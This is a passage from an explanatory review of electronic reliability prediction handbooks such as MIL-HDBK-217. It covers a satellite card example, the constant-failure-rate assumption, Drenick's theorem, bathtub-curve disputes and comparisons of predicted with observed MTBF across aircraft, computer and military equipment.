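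The handbook does not permit either line. The Department of Defense calls extrapolating the model's factors beyond the tables "completely invalid", although on the same page it accepts extrapolation as a way to deal with gradual changes in technology. A note under the complexity table refers users to a separate model for chips with more than 60,000 gates made in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. That model uses the chip's area and smallest feature size instead of the gate count. The guidelines don't apply it or give the chip's dimensions. For example, the smallest dimensions in that model's table (0.8-micrometer features and an area of up to 0.4 square centimeters), with an ordinary commercial process and the worst rating for static electricity, give about 790 FIT. So a large part of the 4,796 FIT may come from using the wrong model.

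The Aerospace Corporation called its own result ridiculous. Changing the quality factor from 10 to 1, as suggested in VITA 51.1, would still have given about 480 FIT, which it thought many reliability engineers would find implausible. It then telephoned the vendor, whose accelerated life tests implied 31.2 FIT at 46°C. The original handbook figure is 154 times as high. The vendor's testing on the ground doesn't explain the gap, because the handbook's environment factor for microcircuits is 0.5 in a laboratory and in orbit.

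The vendor's 31.2 FIT also depends on assumptions, since someone had to convert results from hot chips to normal temperatures, but it is much easier to believe than 4,796 FIT. The vendor's rate means that about one in 3,700 of these chips would fail in each year of continuous use, whereas the higher rate means about 4 percent would, and the vendor's customers would surely notice that many failures.

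### The whole card

The card has 100 parts, and The Aerospace Corporation assumed that it fails if any of them fails. Adding up the handbook figures gives about 20,800 FIT. The guidelines also give a second total of about 190 FIT, which uses whichever source seemed best for each part. These sources include vendor tests, corrected handbook formulas, newer handbooks such as FIDES, and field data.

If the failure rate is constant, the card has a 40 percent chance of surviving five years in orbit according to the first figure and a 99 percent chance according to the second. The designer would probably have to add a backup card under the first figure but not under the second.

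The guidelines conclude from the gap that engineers need to modernize their predictions. Sorting the two totals by type of part shows where the gap comes from:

| Parts | "217" column (FIT) | Mixed sources (FIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Four USB bridges | 19,190 | 104 |
| The other 27 integrated circuits | 315 | 32 |
| Ten small switching transistors | 640 | 8 |
| Eight 10-microfarad capacitors | 280 | 3 |
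| Inductors and transformers | 278 | 23 |
| Everything else | 144 | 20 |

The four USB bridges account for about 92 percent of the higher total, so most of the difference between the two totals depends on one extrapolated factor. Without the bridges, the totals are about 1,660 and 86 FIT, and the ratio falls from 110 to 19, which is still large.

The "217" column is also only partly a handbook prediction. For all 27 of the other integrated circuits, the entry is exactly ten times the figure from the vendor or from a life test. Someone apparently multiplied those figures by the commercial quality factor of 10 instead of working through the handbook's formulas. The formulas could have given a very different number. For example, one of the 27 is a memory chip of 4 billion bits, and the handbook's memory table stops at 1 million. The columns appear to have been swapped in three rows of military-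 and space-grade parts, with the corrected value under "217", but these rows add up to less than 1 FIT.

Both totals leave out the solder joints and the plated holes in the board, which the handbook procedure requires.

The lower total is more plausible, but much of it is based on weak evidence. More than half comes from the USB bridges, whose failure rate came from one telephone call. Another 11 percent comes from a transformer that the designers had not yet chosen, so the analysts used a commercial database of field failures. Its seven records for similar transformers range from 0.023 to 17.5 failures per million hours, a factor of about 760. The Aerospace Corporation ranks flight data as the best source of failure rates, but only one type of part on the card, a small connector, has any. These connectors had accumulated more than two billion hours on GPS satellites without a failure, but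 they contribute less than 1 percent of the total.

Nobody can check either total against experience, because the card does not exist. The guidelines leave it to future work to compare the old and new methods with the flight records of a real satellite program. Until that is done, the example is evidence that the methods disagree by a large factor, but only weak evidence of how accurate the lower figure is.

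### What a designer can learn from the result

The ranking of parts by their contribution to the total is more useful to a designer than the total itself. On this card, both methods rank the USB bridges first, but the rankings differ after that. In the "217" column, the ten switching transistors come next, with 640 FIT against 225 for the large memory chip. With mixed sources, the memory chip and the transformer come next, and the transistors contribute only 4 percent. A designer who relied on the "217" ranking would therefore spend time on transistors that contribute little in the mixed-source prediction.

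If the factors are right, the formulas also show how much a design change would alter the failure rate. Cooling the ceramic capacitor by 10 degrees would lower its predicted failure rate by about a third. Running it at half its rated voltage instead of a quarter would raise the rate by 47 percent. The quality factor has a much larger effect, so the quickest way to improve a prediction is often to claim a better quality grade. The Department of Defense warned in 1991 that people who see the prediction only as a number to beat can usually beat it without any effect on the system.

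The predicted failure rate does not show how a part will fail. The part models combine sudden failures and permanent drift, such as a resistor moving out of tolerance, in one rate. But the effect on a circuit can depend on how the part fails. A capacitor that shorts out a power supply may disable the whole card, while one that fails open may have no visible effect if others are connected in parallel with it.

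The precision of the printed rates is misleading too. They are single best estimates, and Peter and colleagues note that MIL-HDBK-217F does not give confidence levels or explain the sources of uncertainty. An analyst who reports 0.350 FIT cannot tell from the method whether the true rate is likely to be within 10 percent of that figure or within a factor of 10.

Peter and colleagues also object that the handbook doesn't help designers understand or control the causes of failure. Ceramic chip capacitors, for instance, can crack when a circuit board bends. The capacitor formula has no term for bending, so the predicted failure rate would stay at 0.350 FIT even if the designer moved the capacitor away from the edge of the board, where the strain may be greatest.

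## The assumption that the failure rate is constant

MIL-HDBK-217 gives a part the same failure rate in its first hour of use as in its tenth year. Engineers rely on this assumption when they add up the failure rates of the parts on a list, and researchers have been reporting data that contradict it since 1961.

### Where the assumption came from

Peter and colleagues trace the constant failure rate to actuarial studies of mortality for the insurance industry. This is doubtful because adult death rates rise steeply with age. They cite Epstein and Sobel's *Some Theorems Relevant to Life Testing from an Exponential Distribution* (1954), but its abstract is about life tests and doesn't mention insurance. Actuaries more plausibly supplied the bathtub curve, which Gaonkar (2021), in *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, traces to a late seventeenth-century life-table paper.

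Statisticians were studying random failures of equipment by the late 1940s. *Examination of some models of failure of equipment during operation* (Davis and Howard, 1948), written for the US research organization RAND, compared simple models of "chance" failure. *An Analysis of Some Failure Data* (Davis, 1952) compared failure records from machines and people with an exponential and a normal theory of failure.

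Epstein and Sobel then made the exponential distribution the basis of a cheap test. Suppose that a laboratory puts $n$ units on test and stops at the $r$th failure. If $x_1, \dots, x_r$ are the times of the failures, the estimate of the mean life is the total device-hours divided by the number of failures:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_r + (n-r)\,x_r}{r}$$

Epstein and Sobel (1953), in *Life Testing*, showed that for certain distributions, including the exponential, an estimate from the first $r$ failures in a larger sample is just as accurate as one from $r$ units run until all have failed. With exponential lifetimes, it takes on average 2.9 mean lives for all ten units in a sample of ten to fail, while the tenth failure among 100 units comes after an average of 0.105 mean lives, or 28 times sooner.

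The Defense Department adopted these procedures in its handbook H108 in 1960. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, wrote that the procedures were widely used and had an "undeniable computational simplicity and elegance". The parts list was just as easy to handle, because constant failure rates can be added together. Peter and colleagues quote a 1990 history by McLinn, who thought that engineers had become more committed to spreading the constant-rate model than to checking its accuracy.

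### What the assumption implies

If the failure rate is constant, an old part is as good as a new one, so nobody should ever replace a working part as a precaution. It also makes no difference whether a laboratory tests 1,000 parts for 100 hours or 100 parts for 1,000 hours. (Some recent models of AI agents make the same assumption about failures during long tasks.)

The failure rate of parts that wear out rises with age. For example, a part whose life follows a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and a characteristic life of 100,000 hours has a mean life of $100{,}000 \times \Gamma(4/3)$, or about 89,300 hours, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The table compares this part with one that has the same mean life but a constant failure rate.

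| Age (hours) | Failed by this age, Weibull | Failed by this age, constant rate | Survivors that fail in the next 10,000 hours, Weibull | Same, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| 50,000 | 11.8% | 42.9% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 67.4% | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| 150,000 | 96.6% | 81.4% | 51.4% | 10.6% |

By 10,000 hours, about a hundred times as many units of the constant-rate part have failed. An engineer who knew only the mean life and assumed a constant rate would therefore expect far too many early failures and order far too many spares.

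The error is in the opposite direction when the engineer starts from a short test. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 of the Weibull parts and stops at the first failure, which comes after 8,930 hours on average. Epstein and Sobel's formula gives a mean life of 8.93 million hours, or about 1,000 years, which is 100 times too high.

Barlow and Proschan proved that this kind of test overestimates mean life whenever the failure rate rises with age, by a factor of at most $n/r$. They also discuss an example by Zelen and Dannemiller, who in 1961 considered a test of 28 units that stops at the 14th failure, with a target mean life of 1,000 hours. If the parts wear out, the test is likely to pass batches whose mean life is well below the target. The manufacturer still has the intended protection against losing a good batch, but the buyer has lost the protection against accepting a bad one. (The buyer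 is safer if the target is the age by which only a small percentage of units may fail.)

### Drenick's theorem

The best argument for a constant rate is about whole systems, and it allows every part to wear out. In 1960 Drenick proved that failures of a complex repaired system tend towards an exponential distribution, almost regardless of how long its individual parts last. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, set out the conditions:

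- The system has a large number of parts in series, so any part's failure is a system failure.
- The parts fail independently.
- Someone repairs or replaces a failed part immediately, and the part is then as good as new.
- The system has run long enough to reach a steady state, in which the parts have a stable mixture of ages.
- No part accounts for more than a negligible share of the failures.

A technical condition also limits how likely a part is to fail immediately after replacement, and all commonly used distributions satisfy it.

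In the steady state, a part with reliability function $R_i$ and mean life $\mu_i$ has the following chance of failing in the next $t$ hours:

$$\frac{1}{\mu_i}\int_0^t R_i(u)\,du \approx \frac{t}{\mu_i}$$

The approximation holds when $t$ is short compared with the life of the part, because almost every new part survives that long. A system with many parts usually has its next failure within such a short time, so the shape of each part's distribution hardly matters. Multiplying the chances of survival gives

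$$R_{\text{system}}(t) \approx \prod_i\left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_i}\right) \approx \exp\left(-t\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i}\right)$$

Telephone engineers had long assumed the same thing about calls reaching an exchange from thousands of subscribers, and Palm published the first proof in 1943. In simulations by Collins and Huzurbazar, only ten parts with gamma-distributed lives were needed to come close to an exponential distribution, although a system with a mixture of distributions needed more. They also applied the theorem to the pipes of nuclear power plants. A plant can have more than 40 miles of piping, and the available records allow only an estimate of the average failure rate for each element.

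#### Where the conditions fail

Equipment takes a long time to reach the steady state. *Failure of Complex Equipment* (1953) had already distinguished equipment whose parts are all new from equipment that has run for a long time with replacements. A new system of 100 of the Weibull parts above runs for about 19,200 hours before its first failure, but in the steady state it fails every 893 hours on average. One full round of replacements takes about ten years of continuous use.

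Herbach, Greenwood and Blumenthal, in *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems*, concluded that much equipment does not last long enough to reach the steady state. They recalculated the time to the next failure for systems of 64, 256 and infinitely many identical parts, over a range where its distribution differs markedly from exponential. The US Air Force also assumed a constant failure rate when planning for new components. In *A Description of Expected Failure Rates of Newly Acquired Components*, two of its captains, Erickson and Hammond, compared that assumption with simulated failures before the steady state.

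Without repair, a system never reaches the steady state. If 100 new Weibull parts with shape 3 are in series, the time to the first failure also has a Weibull distribution with shape 3, so adding parts brings it no closer to an exponential. Drenick proved a version of the theorem for first failures, but under different conditions, which these parts can't meet because their failure rate starts at zero. The satellite card won't reach the steady state either, because nobody will repair it in orbit. It would also fail the condition about dominant parts, because its four USB bridges dominate both predicted totals.

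Gaonkar rejects the argument that combining many mechanisms produces a constant failure rate, arguing that the system's rate depends on which mechanism dominates at each age. This is a good reply for disk drives, the example Gaonkar cites, and for other products that people replace whole. It doesn't refute Drenick's theorem for a radar or a telephone exchange that technicians have kept running for decades.

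Even there, the theorem gives handbooks limited support. It justifies adding up the parts' rates only if each rate is one divided by the part's mean life. Handbook rates are failures divided by device-hours, and many of those hours may come from young equipment. For the Weibull part, the short test above would give 112 FIT, while the steady-state rate is about 11,200 FIT.

### Screening and random shocks

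Defenders of the constant rate also argue that manufacturers and owners can avoid the high failure rates at both ends of the bathtub curve. Burn-in removes the weak units before delivery, and the owner retires the equipment before it wears out. In between, they argue, electronic parts fail only from random shocks such as voltage surges, so the failure rate is constant if the shocks arrive at a constant average rate.

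Good evidence supports the first step. Gaonkar reports that Hester and colleagues studied about 638,000 components in commercial aircraft equipment and found that further screening by equipment makers added nothing to the component manufacturers' own screening. In another study of a Honeywell gyroscope, unscreened commercial parts ran for more than 200 million part-hours without a failure.

Gaonkar takes the gyroscope as evidence that the parts had no period of early failures. The earlier calculation for a test without failures gives an average failure rate below 11.5 FIT over the 200 million hours, with 90 percent confidence. But the rate could have been constant, rising or falling and still produced no failures, which makes the rest of the argument hard to test.

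### Falling failure rates

The first test data to contradict the constant failure rate suggested that the failure rates of electronic systems were decreasing, whereas critics of the handbooks now mostly say that failure rates rise. Peter and colleagues cite two 1961 papers with such data, one by Milligan and one by Pettinato and McLaughlin. Supporters of the constant rate treated the results as anomalies, and some later explained them as "endless burn-in".

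In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), Frank Proschan analyzed the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners. The records of each aircraft were consistent with a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between aircraft, so the failure rate appeared to fall when he pooled the records.

Proschan proved that this always happens when someone pools units with different constant rates. If a fraction $p_i$ of the units has failure rate $\lambda_i$, the failure rate of the whole group is an average over the units still working:

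$$h(t) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}}{\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}}$$

Units with high failure rates fail first, so the average rate of the surviving units falls. Suppose that half of a batch has a rate of 100 failures per million hours and the other half has a rate of 10. The average starts at 55. After 20,000 hours, the high-rate units make up only 14 percent of the survivors and the average has fallen to 23, although no individual unit has become more reliable.

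A falling rate in pooled data is therefore compatible with constant rates for individual units. A pooled rate can also look constant while the rates of individual units rise, because bad units drop out as the remaining ones wear out. Handbook data combine manufacturers, grades and environments, so even a constant pooled rate would be weak evidence that any particular part has a constant rate.

Peck's semiconductor tests, published in 1971, showed a failure rate that fell for many thousands of hours. Engineers first attributed this to "freaks" and later to an extended period of early failures. Bellcore, the telephone companies' research laboratory, and SAE, the car engineers' society, had constant-rate methods of their own. Bellcore then extended the early period to 10,000 hours, and SAE extended it to 100,000. At 100,000 hours, the supposedly constant phase would begin after more than 11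 years of continuous operation, or after 137 years in a car driven for two hours a day.

### The dispute over the bathtub curve

Wong attacked the bathtub curve in a 1981 paper on its demise. According to Peter and colleagues, Ryerson reported claims the following year that data contradicting the constant rate had been fraudulently manipulated, but gave no analysis or explanation to support them. Readers cannot assess the accusation without knowing which records were allegedly altered and how.

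In a passage that Gaonkar quotes, Wong argued that failures looked random in the original data from the 1950s because the records were contaminated by problems including accidents, botched repairs, poor failure reports, equipment of mixed ages and unreliable records of operating time. Electronics Cooling gives nearly the same list, so it is probably repeating Wong's argument rather than confirming it. The explanation is plausible, since a mixture of ages alone can hide wear-out, but neither account includes a reanalysis of the old records.

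In 1989 Wong and Lindstrom proposed a "roller coaster" failure rate curve with several humps. A hump appears when some units share a hidden flaw that takes time to cause a failure. Suppose that 2 percent of units have a flaw that gives them a Weibull life with shape 3 and a characteristic life of 5,000 hours, and that the rest fail at 1 per million hours. The failure rate for the whole batch rises to nearly 6 per million hours at about 4,400 hours and falls back to 1 by 10,000 hours. Several such flaws would produce several humps. Gaonkar also cites Jensen and Petersen, who found spikes of this kind in the failure rates of electronic devices.

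*A Critical Look at the Bathtub Curve* (2003), by Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman, criticizes the curve on mathematical grounds rather than with new failure data. The traditional curve begins with a failure rate that falls from age zero. If defective units take some time to fail, as in the example above, the rate must rise before it falls. If burn-in stopped before that peak, some defective units would reach customers with part of their life already used up.

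### Rising failure rates and flat ones

*An Assessment of Validity of the Bathtub Model Hazard Rate Trends* (Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments and field data on electronics and recommends that engineers stop using any preconceived model of the failure rate. Gaonkar's thesis from the same year cites more than 55 case studies. One of its tables lists 22 studies in which researchers fitted Weibull distributions. Every shape parameter is above 1, ranging from just over 1.2 for some power diodes to more than 38 for a power electronic module.

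These studies show convincingly that electronic parts can wear out, but they are weaker evidence about what fails in service. Most of them seem to be tests of a single kind of part, such as a solder joint or a light-emitting diode, and wear-out is to be expected when a test continues until most units fail. A solder joint with a shape parameter of 4.4 and a characteristic life of 50 years has only a 1 in 25,000 chance of failing in its first five years, so nearly all the failures that the owner sees in that time could have other causes.

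The field data in the thesis are more mixed. In one study of machining centers, the shape parameter was 1.17 for the electrical system, 1.77 for the computer control and 2 for the motor controls. All three are above 1, so the failure rate rises with age, but at 1.17 it rises by only 48 percent when the age increases tenfold. Few handbook predictions are accurate enough for that to matter. A separate analysis of the electronics in computer-controlled machine tools gave a shape of 3.34, at which the failure rate rises more than 200-fold over the same increase in age.

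Gaonkar also cites a 1968 United Airlines report in which 96 percent of items did not follow the bathtub curve. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* attributes the finding to Nowlan and Heap, who published it in their 1978 report on aircraft maintenance. But their report doesn't support a general claim that failure rates rise. For 89 percent of the items, the rate settled at a constant or slowly rising level, in most cases after a period of early failures. The other 11 percent showed clear signs of aging, including the 4 percent that followed the bathtub curve. This is evidence against the bathtub curve and largely in favor of a constant rate after early life, at least for the kinds of items that airlines repair and reuse.

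Hard drives provide the largest recent set of public data. *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* covers about 317,000 drives at the cloud storage company Backblaze in mid-2025. Their annual failure rate was about 1.3 percent in the first year of use, stayed fairly even for most of their lives, and then rose steeply to a peak of 4.25 percent at 10 years and 3 months. The peak was 13.73 percent at 3 years and 3 months in the company's 2013 analysis, and 14.24 percent at 7 years and 9 months in its 2021 analysis.

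The first-year rate corresponds to an MTBF of about 77 years, but the failure rate rises steeply long before drives reach that age. The figures do not follow one batch from installation to failure, because the oldest drives are different models from the newest and Backblaze sometimes retires drives that still work.

### When a constant rate is good enough

For a part with a Weibull life, the failure rate changes by a factor of $(t_2/t_1)^{\beta-1}$ between ages $t_1$ and $t_2$. A constant rate is a usable approximation if this change is small compared with the other errors in the prediction. The change may be small because $\beta$ is close to 1, or because the prediction covers a short part of the product's life and the data come from units of the same age. A constant rate is also usable for forecasting repairs and spares for a large system in Drenick's steady state, or for a fleet whose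 mix of ages stays about the same.

Assuming a constant failure rate is misleading when setting a replacement age or extrapolating from a short test to a whole service life. It is also risky for new equipment that will not be repaired, unless separate evidence shows that wear-out comes after the mission ends. A background paper in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) discourages the exponential assumption in general, except where it has good physical, empirical and practical support.

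This evidence can matter on a five-year satellite mission that uses the Weibull part. The test that stopped at the first failure gave 112 FIT, so a designer who assumed a constant rate would expect a 0.5 percent chance of losing the part during the mission, when the true chance is 8 percent.

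## Handbook predictions compared with observed failures

The most direct way to judge a handbook is to use it to predict the failure rate of some equipment and then count how often the equipment fails. Few people have published such comparisons. Derr (1985), in *Reliability Prediction of Automotive Electronics*, blamed this partly on the amount of work involved.

In published results, computers and airline equipment have mostly failed less often than engineers predicted, by a factor of between 2 and 12, while US defense systems have mostly failed more often, in the worst case 218 times as often as predicted. A prediction is pessimistic if its failure rate is too high and its MTBF too low, and optimistic if the reverse is true.

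### Ground equipment, cars and computers

*Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton, 1968), written for the Air Force's RADC laboratory, reports one of the largest early comparisons. The comparison covered 37 pieces of equipment at fixed ground sites, including radars, receivers, displays and computers. The designs dated from 1959 to 1967 and ranged from tubes to integrated circuits. The study compared field failure records with new predictions made using the 1967 edition of RADC's Reliability Notebook.

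Some equipment had an observed MTBF well above the prediction, while some analog equipment fell well below it. In another comparison of transmitters, receivers, computers and displays, the team tried dividing the predicted failure rates by four, which suggests that many were several times too high. Bellinger and colleagues worked out correction factors that made the predictions more accurate. RADC's evaluator accepted the factors but wrote that the prediction process still needed major improvements, including separate methods for digital and analog equipment.

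Derr found the closest agreement for a handbook when he compared MIL-HDBK-217D predictions with field data for eight electronic modules used in cars. The predictions ranged from 39 percent too low to 107 percent too high, and the nominal predictions were about 24 percent above the field levels. All eight were therefore within a factor of about 2.1, which is impressive for a method in which the quality factor alone can change the prediction by much more. Derr could not determine whether the remaining error came from the handbook or the field data.

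Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines for banks and stock exchanges, had used handbooks for years and found their predictions very conservative. Tandem was pleased that its products did better than predicted, but it also wanted realistic figures for setting reliability goals and planning service. Wood and Elerath (1994), in *A comparison of predicted MTBFs to field and test data*, compared predictions from Bellcore's handbook with data gathered on a number of Tandem's products in 1991 and 1992.

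Peter and colleagues put five of Tandem's results in a table with figures for aircraft equipment and other computers. Most of the aircraft figures come from Leonard and Pecht, and the server and workstation figures from Hergatt.

| Equipment | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
| Bleed air control (air drawn from the engines) | 44,000 | 28,261 | 0.64 |
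| Tandem hard disk | – | – | 2.0 |
| Tandem processor board | – | – | 2.5 |
| Tandem controller board | – | – | 2.5 |
| Tandem power supply | – | – | 3.5 |
| PW2000 jet engine control | 10,889 | 42,000 | 3.9 |
| JT9D jet engine control | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4.0 |
| Tandem memory board | – | – | 5.0 |
| Spoiler control (panels on the wing) | 8,800 | 62,979 | 7.2 |
| PC server | 2,070 | 15,600 | 7.5 |
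| Office workstation | 7,800 | 92,000 | 11.8 |
| Avionics processor board | 20,450 | 243,902 | 11.9 |
| Yaw damper (stops an aircraft swinging from side to side) | 4,600 | 55,993 | 12.2 |

Twelve of the 14 predictions were pessimistic, and the median ratio was about 4. An airline that bought spares using the yaw damper prediction would have bought about 12 times as many as it needed.

The ratios in the table differ by a factor of more than 20, so no single correction factor would fix the predictions. The predictions can also rank two products in the wrong order of reliability. The audio selector and the bleed air control had higher predicted MTBFs than the spoiler control and the yaw damper, but both failed more often.

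#### Two mistakes in the appendix

Peter and colleagues misdescribe two of these results in the text of their appendix. Their table shows workstation and server MTBFs 11.8 and 7.5 times as high as predicted, but they write that the MTBFs were three orders of magnitude higher. The table also shows that Wood and Elerath measured MTBFs two to five times as high as predicted, but Peter and colleagues write that these were considerably lower. Wood and Elerath themselves call the predictions conservative.

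The table is right in both cases. The first mistake makes the handbook look about a hundred times worse than it was, and the second reverses the direction of the error. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2017) correctly describes Tandem's field MTBFs as 1.5 to 5 times the predicted values. Das and Pecht co-authored both works.

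### Several handbooks on the same equipment

Many companies knew their predictions were inaccurate but thought this was acceptable. If a handbook was always pessimistic, they could apply a standard adjustment factor. Jones and Hayes (1999), in *A comparison of electronic-reliability prediction models*, tested this idea at Loughborough University by applying several handbooks to the same equipment.

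The data came from a database that the university had built with British and Danish manufacturers and money from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to Jones's thesis (2008), the database had strict rules for tracing parts, and staff checked all incoming data and regularly rechecked older data. Jones chose six pieces of equipment for which the manufacturers could supply the extra details a prediction needs. He used only handbooks whose underlying data came from similar equipment, so conditions were unusually favorable to the handbooks.

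The predictions were still poor. Some handbooks were pessimistic for one piece of equipment and optimistic for another, so no standard adjustment factor would work. Jones then varied the inputs and found that the handbooks were sensitive to different ones, sometimes non-linearly. Six pieces of equipment are too few to estimate a typical error, but they do show that a handbook can err in either direction.

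Pandian and colleagues describe one of the boards, which came from telecommunications equipment and had 149 components of 18 types. They contradict themselves in one sentence, writing that all the handbooks underestimated the board's failure rate and that its components lasted longer than estimated. The second claim fits their remark that the handbooks "penalized" the board, so they probably meant that the predicted failure rates were too high.

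Oh and colleagues' 2013 study of cooling fans and their control systems, cited by Peter and colleagues, also found large differences between handbooks. MTBFs predicted with MIL-HDBK-217 were wrong by 469 to 663 percent, and those predicted with Telcordia SR-332, the successor to the Bellcore handbook, were wrong by 70 to 300 percent.

#### A radar that fits any prediction

The result can depend as much on the analyst as on the handbook. Pandian and colleagues describe a comparison of predicted and observed failures by Brown, of the defense company Northrop Grumman, for plastic-packaged parts in the AN/APN-241 airborne radar. The field data covered 300,000 operating hours between 1993 and 1999. Brown calculated the MIL-HDBK-217 failure rate with quality factors ranging from 0.25 for the highest grade to 10 for commercial parts.

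The choice of quality factor alone changes the predicted failure rate by a factor of 40. The observed rate lay inside that range, so the handbook predicted too many failures with a high quality factor and too few with a low one. An analyst who already knew the field result could therefore have picked a quality factor that made the handbook look accurate. A comparison is a fair test only if the analyst fixes the inputs before seeing the failures, and short accounts of these studies rarely make clear whether anyone did.

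### US defense systems

*Reliability Predictions* (Jais, Werner and Das, 2013) compares predictions with results for a number of US military programs. AMSAA, the Army systems analysis office where Jais and Werner worked, asked agencies across the Defense Department for predicted MTBFs and those demonstrated in tests or in service. The systems included communications devices, missile launchers and aviation training systems. The comparison includes only predictions based purely on MIL-HDBK-217 or handbooks derived from it.

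Every predicted MTBF exceeded the demonstrated one, by a factor of 1.2 to 218. At the upper end, a system predicted to run for three months between failures would have run for about ten hours. Jais and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation and concluded that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

The correlation is surprisingly weak. The systems were so different that counting their parts might have given a rough idea of which would fail most often. However, a small sample could also weaken the correlation, as could mixing MTBFs demonstrated in tests with those demonstrated in service.

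#### The nine radios

In 1987 the Army was buying SINCGARS, a combat radio for ground and air use, and tested candidates that nine vendors had already developed. Cushing, Mortin and colleagues published the results in *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches* (1993), and Peter and colleagues reproduce them. The ranks below run from highest MTBF to lowest.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Predicted divided by observed | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
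|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 | 5.5 | 9 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 | 4 | 1 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 | 3 | 6 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 | 1 | 2 |

Six predictions were optimistic and three were pessimistic. Vendors D and E predicted the same MTBF, but E's radio failed 12 times as often as D's.

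Peter and colleagues use the table as evidence that handbook predictions cannot rank competing designs. Spearman's rank correlation tests this. It equals 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With $d$ as the difference between a vendor's two ranks and $n$ as the number of vendors,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 55.5}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.54$$

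With a sample of nine, a correlation must be at least about 0.70 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. If the predictions were unrelated to the results, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one about one time in seven. So the test does not show that the predictions contained useful information about the ranking.

The comparison doesn't show that the predictions were useless either. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so the predictions may have ranked the vendors very well or no better than chance. In 24 of the 35 pairs of vendors with different predictions, the vendor with the higher prediction also had the higher observed MTBF. A buyer who chose the highest prediction would have got vendor I's radio, the second best of the nine.

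The predictions were much less accurate about how much the radios' MTBFs differed. The highest MTBF was predicted to be 3.8 times the lowest, but was observed to be 135 times the lowest. A buyer who trusted the predictions might reasonably have accepted a slightly lower MTBF for a lower price, without knowing that some of the radios would fail every few days of continuous use.

The observed figures are uncertain too, and the table does not give the number of failures behind them. If a test stops at the second failure and the failure rate is constant, the 90 percent confidence interval for the MTBF runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 times the estimate. The vendors' tests were presumably of similar length, so the radios with low MTBFs would have had many failures and the best ones few. The ranking of vendors F, I and C is therefore less certain than the poor results of A, B and E, which are much too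 low to be due to chance.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Handbook tables tend to overstate part failure rates because they rely on old data and parts keep improving. Pandian and colleagues give the example of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Its complexity factors were 20 times lower in MIL-HDBK-217F than in the previous edition, 217E, and the latest Bellcore release in the early 1990s had cut DRAM failure rates by a factor of 2 to 4. This is consistent with Tandem's results, where the memory board had the largest error of the five products.

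The penalty for commercial quality has a similar effect. Jones recalls that the handbook's multipliers ruled out plastic-packaged parts in some military applications, although engineers had seen the same parts work very reliably in similar civilian systems. Commercial computers are full of such parts, so the penalty affects their predictions most.

An error in the other direction comes from failures that the handbook leaves out, since a sum of part failure rates does not include software faults or badly designed circuits. Suppose that a handbook overstates the failure rates of parts by a factor $k$, and that parts cause a fraction $s$ of all the failures that users record. Then

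$$\frac{\text{observed MTBF}}{\text{predicted MTBF}} = k\,s$$

With $k = 4$, the observed MTBF is twice the prediction if parts cause half of the failures, but only 40 percent of the prediction if they cause a tenth. A mature airliner component, whose maker has had years to remove design faults, is likely to be closer to the first case, and a new military system on its first trials is likely to be closer to the second.

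This can't be the whole explanation for the worst defense systems. Even if the part failure rates were exactly right, a prediction 218 times too high would mean parts caused less than half a percent of the failures. It seems more likely that the analyst also used unrealistic inputs, or that a serious design fault made the system fail repeatedly.

Contractors also have a reason to choose favorable inputs. They made the predictions in the survey themselves, and a contractor whose prediction falls short of the required MTBF may lose the contract. Because a quality factor can change the result as much as it did for Brown's radar, a contractor can reach an optimistic prediction without dishonesty, by consistently making generous judgments. A computer maker that predicts its own service costs has less to gain from this. The comparisons don't show how much of the error comes from incentives, because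 they don't separate part failures from other failures. If part failures alone matched the prediction, the inputs would not be the source of the error.

### What counts as a failure

The observed MTBF depends on which events record keepers count as failures. Electronics Cooling points out that removing a unit from an aircraft or a rack does not necessarily mean a part has failed, since many removed units work normally when retested.

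Suppose a set of radios runs for a total of 100,000 hours and technicians remove ten of them. Four work normally on the bench, four have software or assembly faults, and two have a failed part. The MTBF is 10,000 hours if the owner counts all removals, about 17,000 hours if the owner counts only confirmed faults, and 50,000 hours if the owner counts only failed parts. A handbook prediction of 20,000 hours would look optimistic compared with the first figure and pessimistic compared with the last.

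Wrong assumptions about operating hours can also distort the observed MTBF. If a manufacturer assumes its office computers run day and night when they run eight hours a day, the observed MTBF comes out three times too high. Customers who throw away broken units without reporting them raise it further. These errors make predictions look more pessimistic than they are. Both are more likely for commercial products than for aircraft equipment, whose operators log flight hours and repairs.

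#### Tests and field use

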